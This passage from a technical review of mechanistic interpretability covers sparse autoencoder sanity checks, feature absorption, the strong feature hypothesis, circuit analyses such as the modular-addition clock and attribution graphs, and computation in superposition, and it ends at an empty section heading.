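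These results weaken any argument based on what single neurons respond to, including the one about compound words. They matter less for sparse autoencoders, which are used to find directions and don't depend on why neurons are polysemantic. The results leave open whether a network shares neurons between features because it has too few to give each feature its own.

### How much do the learned directions matter?

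If autoencoders work because they find the network's features, then preventing them from learning directions should make their scores much worse. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested this on Gemma-2-2B, a language model with 2,304 dimensions. One version of the autoencoder had its directions fixed at random values. In another, each direction could change but had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. A third had its encoder fixed at random values, which largely determined in advance which inputs would activate each latent. The rest of each autoencoder was trained as usual.

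| BatchTopK autoencoder | Variation captured | Detecting a concept from one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near a random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Guessing scores 0.5 on concept detection. The editing test transfers latents from one word to another, such as from "Tokyo" to "Paris", and checks that the model then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. In another test, one language model described a latent and another used the description to predict which texts would activate it. The fully trained version scored 0.90 and the version kept near its random start scored 0.88.

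This is strong evidence that an autoencoder can score well on these tests without finding the network's features. It is weaker evidence that the learned directions are useless. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its random start can still turn about 37 degrees. If a feature is at right angles to that start, the turn is enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with the feature, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. So the restricted autoencoder could not match such a feature exactly, but it could learn a lot about it. When the directions were completely fixed, both reconstruction and editing got clearly worse.

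Harder tests separate trained autoencoders from random ones more clearly. In a study that Shi and colleagues describe, researchers edited a few latents to try to control how GPT-2 small completes sentences about who gave something to whom. Autoencoders with directions fixed at random did much worse than trained ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) used latents to match corresponding terms, for example in formal mathematics or across languages. The trained autoencoder beat a random one of the same size and sparsity in 16 of 17 comparisons and tied in the other.

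In chess, researchers can check latents against the known state of the board. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders on a transformer that had learned from records of chess games, then tried to reconstruct the board from the latents. The reconstructions scored 0.85 out of 1, compared with 0.01 when the transformer had random weights. Linear probes scored 0.98, so the autoencoders had found real information about the board but missed some of it.

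### Latents that split, absorb and change

A larger autoencoder often splits one latent into several narrower ones. This may reveal finer features, but splitting can lower the training loss even when there are no finer features to find. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues that used artificial data with exactly two features in 100 dimensions. For a wide range of penalties, a randomly constructed autoencoder with 1,000 latents had a lower loss than the best one with two latents.

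Something similar, which researchers call absorption, happens when one feature always comes with another. Suppose "starts with S" has direction w₁ and "is the word 'short'" has direction w₂, where w₁ and w₂ are at right angles and both have length one. On the word "short", h = w₁ + w₂. An autoencoder with one latent for each feature has to activate both, for a penalty of 2λ. If the "short" latent instead has the direction w₁ + w₂ and the S latent is inactive on that word, the reconstruction is just as good, but the penalty falls to √2λ, or about 1.41λ. The S latent then misses a word that starts with S, and this exception is hard to spot from the latent's top examples.

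Chanin and colleagues found this case in Gemma-2-2B. A latent that responded to words starting with S did not activate on "short", but a latent for that specific word did. A newer design, the Matryoshka autoencoder, trains its first few latents to rebuild h without the rest. In one comparison, it reduced absorption on such spelling tasks from 0.49 to 0.05, but captured two percentage points less of the variation in h.

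The latents also depend on the random seed. Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that autoencoders trained on the same data with different seeds learn different features. Some studies find that groups of latents cover the same subspace from run to run, though the individual directions change. The information may therefore be stable while its division into latents is partly arbitrary. This is compatible with superposition, but it means that a list of latents is a poor guide to which features the network represents.

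### Features that need more than one direction

Some properties don't fit on a single line. Engels and colleagues found that language models represent days of the week and months as circles in two-dimensional planes. When they replaced the activations in those planes, the models' answers to simple calendar questions changed. Each circle may be a single two-dimensional feature. But the months also formed a circle in the word-list experiment by Prieto and colleagues, where each month had its own direction, so a circle alone doesn't show that the months share one feature.

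Part of an activation vector may not be a sparse sum at all. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Shi and colleagues report this fit by Engels and colleagues for the share of variation that an autoencoder with m latents misses:

0.186 + 2.708 × m^(−0.317)

With a million latents this is about 0.22. However large m becomes, the formula never falls below 0.186. One possible explanation is dense structure that no small set of directions can describe, but extrapolating a curve doesn't prove that larger or better autoencoders would hit the limit. Circles and dense structure count against the idea that every feature is a single direction, but they don't refute superposition, since planes can overlap just as lines can.

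### The strong feature hypothesis

Lewis Smith, who was working on sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind, made a more general objection in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). He accepted that networks represent many things as directions, but he questioned whether they represent everything this way and whether each direction has a meaning people can understand on its own. If both were true, a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe the model. He thought proposals to make a model safe by listing all its features and checking each one relied on these assumptions.

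There may be no natural list of simple concepts. "Dog", for example, could be one concept or a combination of breeds. A network might represent coloured shapes with three directions for colours and three for shapes, while a large autoencoder learns nine latents for the combinations. The autoencoder's longer list would then be a worse description of the network. Other directions might have no meaning in terms of the input, like a variable that counts how often a program has repeated a step, which someone could understand only by understanding the program.

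Smith also argued that a system can know something without representing it anywhere, which he called tacit representation, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A chess player may picture the board, but choosing a move on the imagined board is as hard as choosing one on the real one. Some machinery must eventually just act, and it might follow the rule for moving a knight without containing a statement of that rule. Similarly, saying that a network recognises Arabic with an Arabic feature doesn't explain how the feature recognises Arabic.

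Smith's clearest example was AlphaZero, a chess program that may prefer a move because of a long search, with no stored reason for the choice. But the search is a separate procedure that calls AlphaZero's network, and Smith said he would be surprised to find a literal search like this inside a language model. The example shows that tacit knowledge is possible, but not how much of it a typical layer has.

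Some readers defended a weaker position. One argued that a network needs a direction wherever it makes a decision, because the boundary between two answers has a perpendicular direction. Another pointed out that current methods may be unable to distinguish a network that lacks complete linear features from one whose linear features people cannot interpret. Smith replied that if part of a network had a clear function but did not fit the linear picture, that would be evidence against it, and he gave the circular features as an example against one-dimensional features. In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that he should have been more confident and that "is wrong" would have been a better title. He still thought autoencoders were useful for exploring a model.

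### What the evidence supports in late 2026

Probes, autoencoders and interventions on many models provide good evidence that some features are linear. In games, researchers can check the answers against the rules, but they still need controls. In the chess study, probes on a network with random weights scored 0.89 on whether a player could still castle, because that depends partly on how many moves have been played. But the move count cannot explain the large gap between trained and random networks in reconstructing the whole board.

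The claim that features outnumber dimensions is plausible but has mostly indirect support. The clearest case is a language model's output layer, which has a direction for every token in a vocabulary larger than its width, but the designers chose those features. For a middle layer, a direct test would be to name more than d features in advance and recover all of them with a single decoder. None of the studies above did this. Different methods of counting components can also give very different results. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) divided the weights of a small language model into simple parts and found between 6,500 and 7,000 in use, whether they allowed half or four times as many candidates as in their main run. In transcoders, which resemble autoencoders but imitate a layer's computation, the number of latents in use grew with the number available.

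Researchers have to check case by case whether the network uses the recovered features. Steering shows that later layers respond when someone changes a direction, but not that they normally rely on it. Autoencoders are trained to capture variation in the activations, so they can also use many latents for directions that have little effect on the output. Shi and colleagues describe one that had 593 latents around a direction whose removal barely affected the output after the first token. Another autoencoder, trained partly to preserve the model's output, had two.

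Conversely, a small part of an activation vector can strongly affect a model's answer. In 2026, Gurnee and colleagues isolated the part of a concept's activation vector that most affected which words a model was likely to output. This part typically accounted for only 6–7% of the variation. Swapping it for another concept's put that concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, while swapping everything else did so in 5%. The experiment used a private model and has no known replication. If the result holds more widely, an autoencoder could reconstruct most of an activation vector and still miss the part that most affects the answer.

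## What is a circuit, and how is one shown to exist?

The circuits hypothesis is one of three claims that Olah and colleagues made in *Zoom In*. The other two are that features, which correspond to directions, are the basic units of neural networks, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks and on different tasks. The last claim is called universality.

When features share neurons, the strength of a connection depends on their directions as well as on the weight matrix W. Between a feature with direction v in one layer and a feature with direction u in the next, it is

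u · Wv

The connection between two features is how much one unit of the earlier feature adds to the later one before the ReLU. In the earlier example, the rotated features were "cat" at (0.71, 0.71) and "car" at (−0.71, 0.71). A neuron in the next layer with weights (0.71, 0.71) has a connection of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 to "cat" and −0.5 + 0.5 = 0 to "car". It therefore responds to "cat" but not to "car", even though it gives equal weight to both neurons below it.

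### Curves, dogs and cars

The main example in *Zoom In* is a family of curve detectors in an early layer of InceptionV1. Each responds to curved edges at one orientation, and together they cover the full range of orientations. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, which applies the same weights at every position in the image. The connection between two of its neurons is therefore a grid of weights, here 5 by 5, one for each relative position of the two neurons.

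The curve detectors get most of their input from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer. When two detectors have the same orientation, the positive weights in the grid connecting them trace a curve, so the later detector responds to short pieces of curve arranged along a longer one. Detectors with opposite orientations are connected by negative weights, and the pattern of weights rotates as the orientation changes.

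Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that these neurons really detect curves. Four rest on the neurons' responses to images: ones generated to excite them, photographs, drawn test curves and rotated photographs. The other three use the circuit. The incoming weights form a recognisable method for finding curves, and the neurons that take input from these curve neurons detect shapes such as circles and spirals. The researchers also set all the weights by hand, following their own explanation, and the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals. This is a demanding test because a vague explanation would not be enough to set the weights. The researchers still found many smaller weights whose role they did not understand.

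Another circuit recognises dog heads. Over three layers, separate pathways detect heads facing left and heads facing right, and each pathway inhibits the other. The pathways then merge into neurons that respond to heads facing either way.

The car detector looks for windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, its signal spreads over dog neurons, which was the early sign of superposition. The network has already separated cars from dogs before this mixing, so the mixing can't be due to a failure to tell them apart. Olah and colleagues suggested that mixing saves neurons, and that later layers can still recover the dog signal as long as cars and dogs don't appear together. The toy model depends on the same condition.

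For universality, they had found curve detectors and one other simple family of detectors in four image networks. They called this evidence anecdotal.

### Testing by intervention

Researchers can read weights by hand when a circuit has a dozen neurons. For larger networks, they usually start with a behaviour and a way to measure it, such as the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a specific wrong one. They then choose the units of the circuit, which may be neurons, learned features or whole components. In a transformer, the components are attention heads, which move information between words, and MLP blocks, layers of neurons that process each word's vector separately. Finally, they look for the connections that matter and test the result by intervening on the network.

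The simplest intervention is ablation, which sets an activation to zero or to its average. Patching replaces the activation with one from another input. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) explains that patching takes three runs. The clean run uses the original prompt, such as one about Dallas. The corrupted run uses a prompt without the relevant information, for example with Oakland in place of Dallas. The last run repeats one of these with a single activation copied from the other.

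Copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether a component is necessary for a behaviour, while copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient. The two tests can give different results. If the behaviour needs both components A and B, corrupting either one destroys it, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. If either component is enough, restoring one brings the behaviour back but corrupting one has no effect, so a researcher who only corrupts components one at a time would miss both.

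Automated methods apply such tests to a whole network. One called ACDC repeatedly removes the connections with the least effect. Faster methods use gradients to estimate each effect, multiplying the change in an activation by the rate at which the output changes with that activation.

The choice of replacement value can reverse a conclusion. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tested a small language model on ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. Giving the selected neurons their values from other capital questions also did almost nothing, because those values hardly varied from question to question. The model's preference depended on a nearly constant signal from these neurons, and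 there was no sign that they carried information about a particular capital. With the zeroing result alone, they could be mistaken for a circuit for capitals.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Researchers commonly judge a circuit by three standards. It is faithful if it produces the behaviour without the rest of the network. With a behaviour score such as a logit, a common measure is

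faithfulness = (circuit's score − score with everything ablated) / (full network's score − score with everything ablated)

If the full network scores 10, the fully ablated network scores 2 and the circuit alone scores 9, the circuit's faithfulness is (9 − 2)/(10 − 2) = 7/8. A circuit is complete if the behaviour disappears when only the circuit is removed. It is minimal if removing any part of it harms the behaviour.

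These standards can conflict. If either of two parts, A or B, is enough to perform the task, a circuit containing only A is faithful and minimal but not complete, because B still works after A is removed. A circuit containing both is complete, but either part could be removed and it would still work.

A circuit's measured faithfulness also depends on which connections the test keeps. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, including those the search rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

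### A network that adds on a circle

One of the most complete circuit analyses is of a small transformer that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113. For 100 + 50, the answer is 150 − 113 = 37. The network is a classifier with C = 113 classes, one for each possible answer. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained it on 30% of all pairs. The network memorised those pairs first and learned to answer the others only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delay known as grokking.

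The network performs addition as rotation. If the numbers 0 to 112 are spaced evenly around a circle, 100 is at 318.6 degrees and 50 is at 159.3 degrees. These angles add up to 477.9 degrees, which is one full turn plus 117.9 degrees, the position of 37.

The network stores the sine and cosine of each angle. Let w = 2πk/113, where the whole number k is the frequency, meaning how many times the numbers wrap around the circle. The computation for inputs a and b then has three steps:

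1. The embedding, which turns each input number into a vector, supplies cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention heads and neurons combine them into cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and into sin(w(a + b)) by a similar formula.
3. The output weights compute the logit for each candidate answer c as cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc), which equals cos(w(a + b − c)).

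The last step needs only a weighted sum, because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed for each candidate answer c. The sum is largest when c is the right answer. With a single frequency, however, the right answer scores 1 and the best wrong answer scores 0.998. The network uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds the results. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer only 2.6, because the five waves peak together only at the right answer.

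Nanda and colleagues found these frequencies by splitting the weights and activations into waves. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were strong in the embedding, and later parts of the network used five of them. The weights from neurons to logits consisted almost entirely of ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. The neurons' output along the ten corresponding directions matched the sines and cosines of w(a + b), which explained 93% to 98% of the variation. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula with a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variation.

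The researchers then replaced or removed parts of the network.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the ten directions the output weights read | 0.00000012 |
| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |

Guessing at random would give a loss of about 4.73. The ten directions are therefore faithful and complete. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits also raised the loss considerably. The weights, activations and interventions all agree, which is much stronger evidence than a faithfulness score alone. But the analysis took a lot of manual work, and the task had a known mathematical structure.

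Finding the circuit also depended on choosing suitable units. Networks trained to multiply with a remainder seemed to use almost every frequency, which suggested a messier method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traced this to the wrong choice of waves and showed that the circuit is simple when described with waves suited to multiplication. Every nonzero remainder is a power of one fixed number, so the network can multiply by adding exponents, on a circle as before.

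### One algorithm or two?

Zhong and colleagues found that some networks average the two input points on the circle instead of adding their angles, according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025). Zhong and colleagues called the averaging method Pizza and the angle-adding method Clock, and showed that one network can use both.

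The average of two points on the circle has length |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, so it is close to zero when the points are almost opposite. The strength of the signal therefore depends on the difference between the two numbers. In Clock it doesn't, so researchers can use this dependence to tell the methods apart. A good fit alone may not distinguish them. In artificial examples, *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) found that each method's formulas explained 81% of the variation produced by the other.

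Networks trained on the same task had learned different circuits, which seemed to be evidence against universality. McCracken and colleagues argue that Clock and Pizza are two versions of a more general algorithm. In each, neurons with a given frequency narrow the answer down to a group of candidates, and the output combines the groups. The number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus (113 in the example above), as their theory predicted. Whether these networks share a mechanism depends on how detailed the description is.

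### Circuits made of learned features

In a language model, researchers need units that are easier to interpret than polysemantic neurons. Sparse autoencoders provide candidates, but their latents only describe the activations at one point, and a signal still has to pass through the model's neurons to get from one set of latents to the next. A transcoder replaces those neurons by learning to predict an MLP block's output from its input, using a few active latents.

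Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used cross-layer transcoders, whose latents can contribute to the outputs of all later blocks as well as their own. If h_ℓ is the input to block ℓ, then

z_ℓ = JumpReLU(U_ℓ h_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = V_{1→ℓ} z₁ + … + V_{ℓ→ℓ} z_ℓ

JumpReLU leaves values above a threshold unchanged and sets the others to zero. Training makes ŷ_ℓ as close as possible to the block's true output while keeping few latents active.

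An 18-layer language model with all its MLP blocks replaced in this way predicted the same most likely next word as the original model in about half of the test cases. The researchers chose cases that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. The transcoder had 10 million latents and an average reconstruction error of 11.5%. For Anthropic's public model Claude 3.5 Haiku, the error was 21.7% with 30 million latents.

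To study a single prompt, the researchers add an error term to each block's output to make up the difference from the original model, and they fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each word draws on the others. The adjusted model then matches the original exactly on that prompt by construction, so the match isn't evidence that the latents explain the computation. But the adjustments make each latent's input a sum of contributions from earlier latents, input words and error terms. An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows. The full graph can have millions of arrows, so the researchers keep only the parts that most influence the output.

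*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, latents for Dallas activate latents for Texas, which combine with latents for capitals to promote "Austin". The Dallas latents also promote "Austin" directly. Suppressing the Dallas latents in the original model weakened the Texas latents but left those for naming a capital largely unaffected. When the researchers replaced the Texas latents with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento", which a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not explain.

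The graphs for arithmetic look less orderly than the circuit for remainders. For 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues found several rough rules working in parallel. Some latents promote answers of about the right size, while another, active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, promotes answers ending in 5.

### How much do attribution graphs explain?

Ameisen and colleagues measure how much of a graph's influence comes from latents and how much from error terms. In one graph they presented as representative, latents and input words supplied 80% of the inputs to nodes, weighted by importance. But only 61% of the influence on the output could be traced all the way back to the input words. The rest started at error terms, which have no explanation and no incoming arrows. On a deliberately garbled request for malware, almost all the nodes on the garbled words were error terms, so the researchers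 couldn't trace why the model refused.

Fixing the attention patterns creates another gap in the explanation. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that the model had copied the letter B from the correct option, but not how it had identified that option as correct. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later extended the graphs to explain attention through interactions between features. The graphs also leave out inactive latents by default, although a model may answer a question because a latent for "can't answer" has been suppressed.

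The remaining arrows predict effects in the original model fairly well. The predicted influence of one latent on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first latent from the original model. Changing activations in both models had similar effects one layer later, but the differences grew with each layer. Cross-layer latents can also skip steps that the original model takes. In one example, a latent for Copenhagen replaced a chain in which the original model may have reinforced "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" over several layers.

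Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from those successes. Other groups can now test the method more widely, since Neuronpedia, a website for exploring learned features, lists versions of it for the open models Gemma, Llama and Qwen.

### Back to images

Researchers have built similar circuits for vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes words. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of three such networks and labelled 6,600 latents by hand. Early layers had latents for colours and lines, and later layers had latents for parts of objects. An early layer of one network had curve detectors covering all orientations,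 so this part of the universality claim extends to a very different type of network.

They built circuits backwards from the output. At each layer, they kept the latents with the strongest estimated effect on those already chosen in the next layer. They averaged each latent over all patches, which makes the circuits much smaller but removes information about where in the image something appears.

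| Circuit in a standard vision transformer | Faithfulness | Behaviour lost when circuit is removed | Effect on later parts of the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best circuit of latents | 94.1% | 99.6% | 54.5% |
| Random latents | 30.2% | 78.1% | 35.6% |
| Best circuit of neurons | 61.4% | 94.2% | not measured |

The scores are averages over circuits of different sizes, on 1,500 images. Latents were clearly better units than neurons. Removing random latents already destroyed 78% of the behaviour, so the second column is less impressive than it looks. The last column shows how much a circuit's later latents weakened when Kim and colleagues removed its latents at one layer. The later latents weakened by only about half, so a circuit can reproduce 94% of a network's behaviour and still miss much of what drives its own latents.

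### Many circuits for the same behaviour

Even a perfect score may not identify one circuit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* by trying every possible circuit in very small networks. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. When they ran each subgraph as if it were a complete network, 85 computed XOR perfectly.

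They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. The same activations often fit several gates. If a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, about 0.5 when only one is 1, and 1 when both are 1, a cut-off of 0.25 makes it an OR gate and 0.75 makes it an AND gate. The 85 circuits had 45,543 consistent interpretations in total, an average of about 536 each.

The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting with two possible algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that could hold the intermediate results. To test each possible match, they changed the intermediate results in both the algorithm and the network, then checked whether the outputs still agreed. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for both algorithms.

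As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations per network rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. In its last few layers, which had three neurons each, they found 3,209 circuits that worked perfectly.

The counts probably exaggerate the disagreement. The search accepted every subgraph that worked, so many of the circuits may differ only in connections that don't matter. XOR also has only four distinct inputs, apart from added noise, so there are few ways to rule out an interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of interpretations, though the decline levelled off after four gates. But some of the explanations are incompatible, since they describe different algorithms or assign the same intermediate result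 to different neurons.

Méloux and colleagues discuss several replies. One is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. Another is to prefer the simplest circuit, but in their experiments this didn't narrow the choice to one. They find it more promising to require that an explanation account for all of the network's states and justify leaving components out, or that it pass several different kinds of test.

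Bayat Makou and colleagues found more reassuring results in larger models. They extracted 75 circuits from five language models that were copying sequences of words, using common words for some circuits and rare words for others. The circuits had different connections, but each worked about as well on the other groups of words. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. They concluded that the search had found different samples of one mechanism. The same tests did detect a difference in small networks trained to use two separate rules. But in a different setting, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that alternative circuits were not interchangeable, so researchers have to test for interchangeability each time.

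Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of 12 chosen neurons in three small language models, using questions that take two steps to answer. One question asks about the enemy of the main character of *The Lion King*, so the model has to identify Simba and then Scar. Replacing the neurons' activations with those from a question about the main character made the models prefer "Simba". In one model, replacing four neurons' activations was enough. Among the questions where replacing all 12 changed the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it for 3 of 10 questions in one model, 7 of 10 in another and 7 of 8 in the third. Such pairs of subsets were more common when the model had been less sure of its original answer.

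## Can a network compute with features that share neurons?

When features share neurons, the connections between them share weights, so some of the connections that researchers read are accidents of the sharing.

### Accidental connections

Let A_ji be the effect that feature i in one layer should have on feature j in the next. Feature i has direction v_i and feature j has direction u_j, all of length one. A simple way to build the weight matrix is to add one piece for each connection, which reads along v_i and writes along u_j:

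W = Σ A_ji u_j v_iᵀ

A researcher who then measures the connection from feature a to feature b gets

u_b · W v_a = A_ba + Σ_{(j,i)≠(b,a)} A_ji (u_b · u_j)(v_i · v_a)

The first term is the intended connection. The sum contains every other connection, scaled by how much the directions overlap at both ends. The sum is zero if the directions within each layer are at right angles.

Suppose the only intended connection runs from "wheel" to "car", with strength 1. If the "dog" direction overlaps with "car" by 0.3, the measured connection from "wheel" to "dog" is 0.3. If "ear" also overlaps with "wheel" by 0.2, the measured connection from "ear" to "dog" is 0.06, although none was intended.

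If two layers each have 1,000 neurons and 10,000 features, there are 100 million connections between features but only a million weights, so training cannot set each connection separately. A layer with fewer features than dimensions, such as a collapsed layer with ten classes, can avoid most of this problem.

In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call the accidental connections interference weights. Their note is informal, and they ask readers to treat its results with low confidence. They take the toy model that compresses and reconstructs features and treat it as a very simple circuit, in which each feature should connect only to itself. They measure the connections as the entries of WᵀW, so every off-diagonal entry is interference. They used 100 features in 20 dimensions, with each feature active on 2% of inputs. If all 100 directions had length one,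 the earlier bound on overlap would put the typical interference weight at 0.2 or more.

In this model the real connections are known. For other networks, Olah and colleagues consider two ways to define which connections are real. One is to compare each measured connection with the value it would have if training could adjust the weight between every pair of features independently. The other is to remove a connection and measure how much the loss rises. When they trained a second network from a different random seed, the real connections were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other.

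Size alone can't always distinguish real weights from interference weights. In a harder version, the network had to apply a sparse table of connections to 128 features squeezed into 16 dimensions, and many interference weights were as large as real ones. The researchers couldn't find a version in which this overlap lasted until training fully converged. But an earlier Anthropic study of a one-layer language model found the same overlap for a feature that responds to base64, a way of writing data as text.

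Both definitions require too much computation to use on large models. Two layers with ten million features each would have 100 trillion connections to test. Methods that need less computation, such as ranking connections by their average effect, looked promising in the toy model. Attribution graphs mostly avoid the problem by describing one prompt at a time, when few features are active and most accidental connections carry no signal.

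Whether researchers can ignore interference weights depends on their purpose. These weights change the network's outputs and may be one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause errors. Olah and colleagues think the weights probably matter less for judging what a model is trying to do, but say they are not fully convinced.

Treating a weight as a sum of pieces, one per connection, as above, is also a simplification. Suppose two features share one dimension in opposite directions, and the next layer should double both. A single weight of 2 does this, but adding a piece for each connection would give 2 + 2 = 4. So a single weight can fully implement two connections, and it can't always be divided between them.

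### From storing features to computing new ones

The toy model only has to return the values it was given. A useful layer also has to produce new features, such as "dog head" from "snout" and "ear". Each new feature requires a nonlinear function, and each neuron supplies only one. Computation in superposition means computing more nonlinear functions than there are neurons.

Elhage and colleagues found an early example of computation with shared neurons in a network that outputs the absolute value of each of its sparse inputs. A separate circuit for each input would need two neurons, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Shi and colleagues describe how the trained network had fewer neurons than inputs, so the inputs shared neurons. Where one input would have activated the wrong output, another neuron inhibited that output, and a final ReLU set the negative result to zero.

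### The AND of every pair

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies a task that is easier to analyse. There are n inputs, each 0 or 1, and at most k are 1 at once. For every pair of inputs, the layer must compute AND, which is 1 only when both are 1. One neuron can do this for one pair, because ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. With one neuron per pair, 1,000 inputs require 499,500 neurons.

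Their construction needs far fewer neurons. Each neuron reads a random subset of the inputs with weight 1 and has an offset of −1, so it is active only when at least two inputs in its subset are active. A linear readout computes "A and B" by averaging the neurons that read both A and B.

For example, take 10,000 neurons that each connect to any given input with probability 0.1. About 100 of them connect to both A and B. The average reading for "A and B" is as follows.

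| Active inputs | Reading for "A and B" |
|---|---|
| A, B | 1 |
| A, B, C | 1.1 |
| A, C | 0.1 |
| A, C, D | 0.2 |
| C, D | 0.01 |

When A and C are active, a tenth of the neurons that read both A and B also read C, and only those give a false signal. Averaging about 100 neurons therefore gives a false reading of 0.1, which typically varies by about 0.03, so a cut-off of 0.5 separates true from false. Each neuron is used for roughly 5,000 pairs. The method depends on sparsity because each extra active input adds another 0.1 to the false reading when A is active.

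For a fixed k, Hänni and colleagues prove that the number of neurons needs to grow only as the eighth power of log n, divided by the square of the permitted error. This is far smaller than the number of pairs only when n is very large. Shi and colleagues calculate that the eighth power is about 25 billion for a million inputs. That is a twentieth of the number of pairs, but a permitted error of 0.1 would multiply it by 100, making it five times the number of pairs. The proof is therefore a poor guide to how many neurons a layer of realistic size would need.

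If the inputs are themselves in superposition, the layer has to read them with some interference, and each neuron adds up small errors from all the inputs in its subset. The width needed grows roughly as √n, ignoring powers of log n.

Errors can also build up from layer to layer. To correct them, Hänni and colleagues alternate layers that compute with layers that push each value back towards 0 or 1. At a fixed sparsity, a network of width d can then imitate a logic circuit of width about d^1.5 on all but a negligible share of inputs. They cite what they consider weak evidence that GPT-2 small may correct errors in this way, which is that its outputs barely change after a small shift in an activation vector.

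They also prove that every pairwise AND can be read out linearly from a sufficiently wide layer with random weights. So, as with other properties, a successful probe for "A and B" doesn't show that the network learned it or uses it.

### A limit from counting

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, study the minimum number of neurons a network needs for a particular task. The network must output the AND of each pair in a list of n′ chosen pairs, in the listed order. A single architecture must handle every such list, with only its parameters changing between lists.

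A counting argument gives a lower bound on the width of a network that makes no errors. The same n′ pairs can appear in n′! different orders, and each order needs different parameters. B bits of parameters allow only 2^B settings, so B must be at least log₂(n′!), which grows as n′ log n′. If the network has a constant number of d-by-d layers and a constant number of bits per parameter, B is proportional to d², so the width d must grow at least as fast as √(n′ log n′).

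For a million outputs, log₂(n′!) is about 18.5 million bits. A single square layer with 16 bits per weight would need a width of roughly 1,100 to hold that many bits. Under the same assumptions, a layer of width d can compute at most about d²/log d features, although it can store exponentially many if only a few are active at once.

The growth rate stays the same even if the network errs on a fixed fraction, less than half, of a chosen set of inputs with two active features. If the order of the outputs doesn't matter, the proven bound is weaker. The bound applies to the whole family of lists, so a network built for one particular list may need less.

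This is why the construction by Hänni and colleagues can use fewer neurons than the bound seems to allow. It has n′ = n(n − 1)/2 outputs, and its width grows roughly as the fourth root of n′, which is below √n′. But computing "every pair" is one fixed task that takes very few bits to specify. The readouts that pick out individual pairs also contain many numbers, which the neuron count leaves out.

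Adler and Shavit also give a construction that nearly reaches their bound when at most two inputs are active. For inputs that feed few outputs, they assign each output its own random set of neurons. Both inputs for that output feed into the set, with an offset of −1, and a readout averages the neurons in the set. The overlap between sets causes interference, which extra steps remove before the next layer. Adler and colleagues later found signs of the same arrangement in the weights of small trained networks.

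### What training finds

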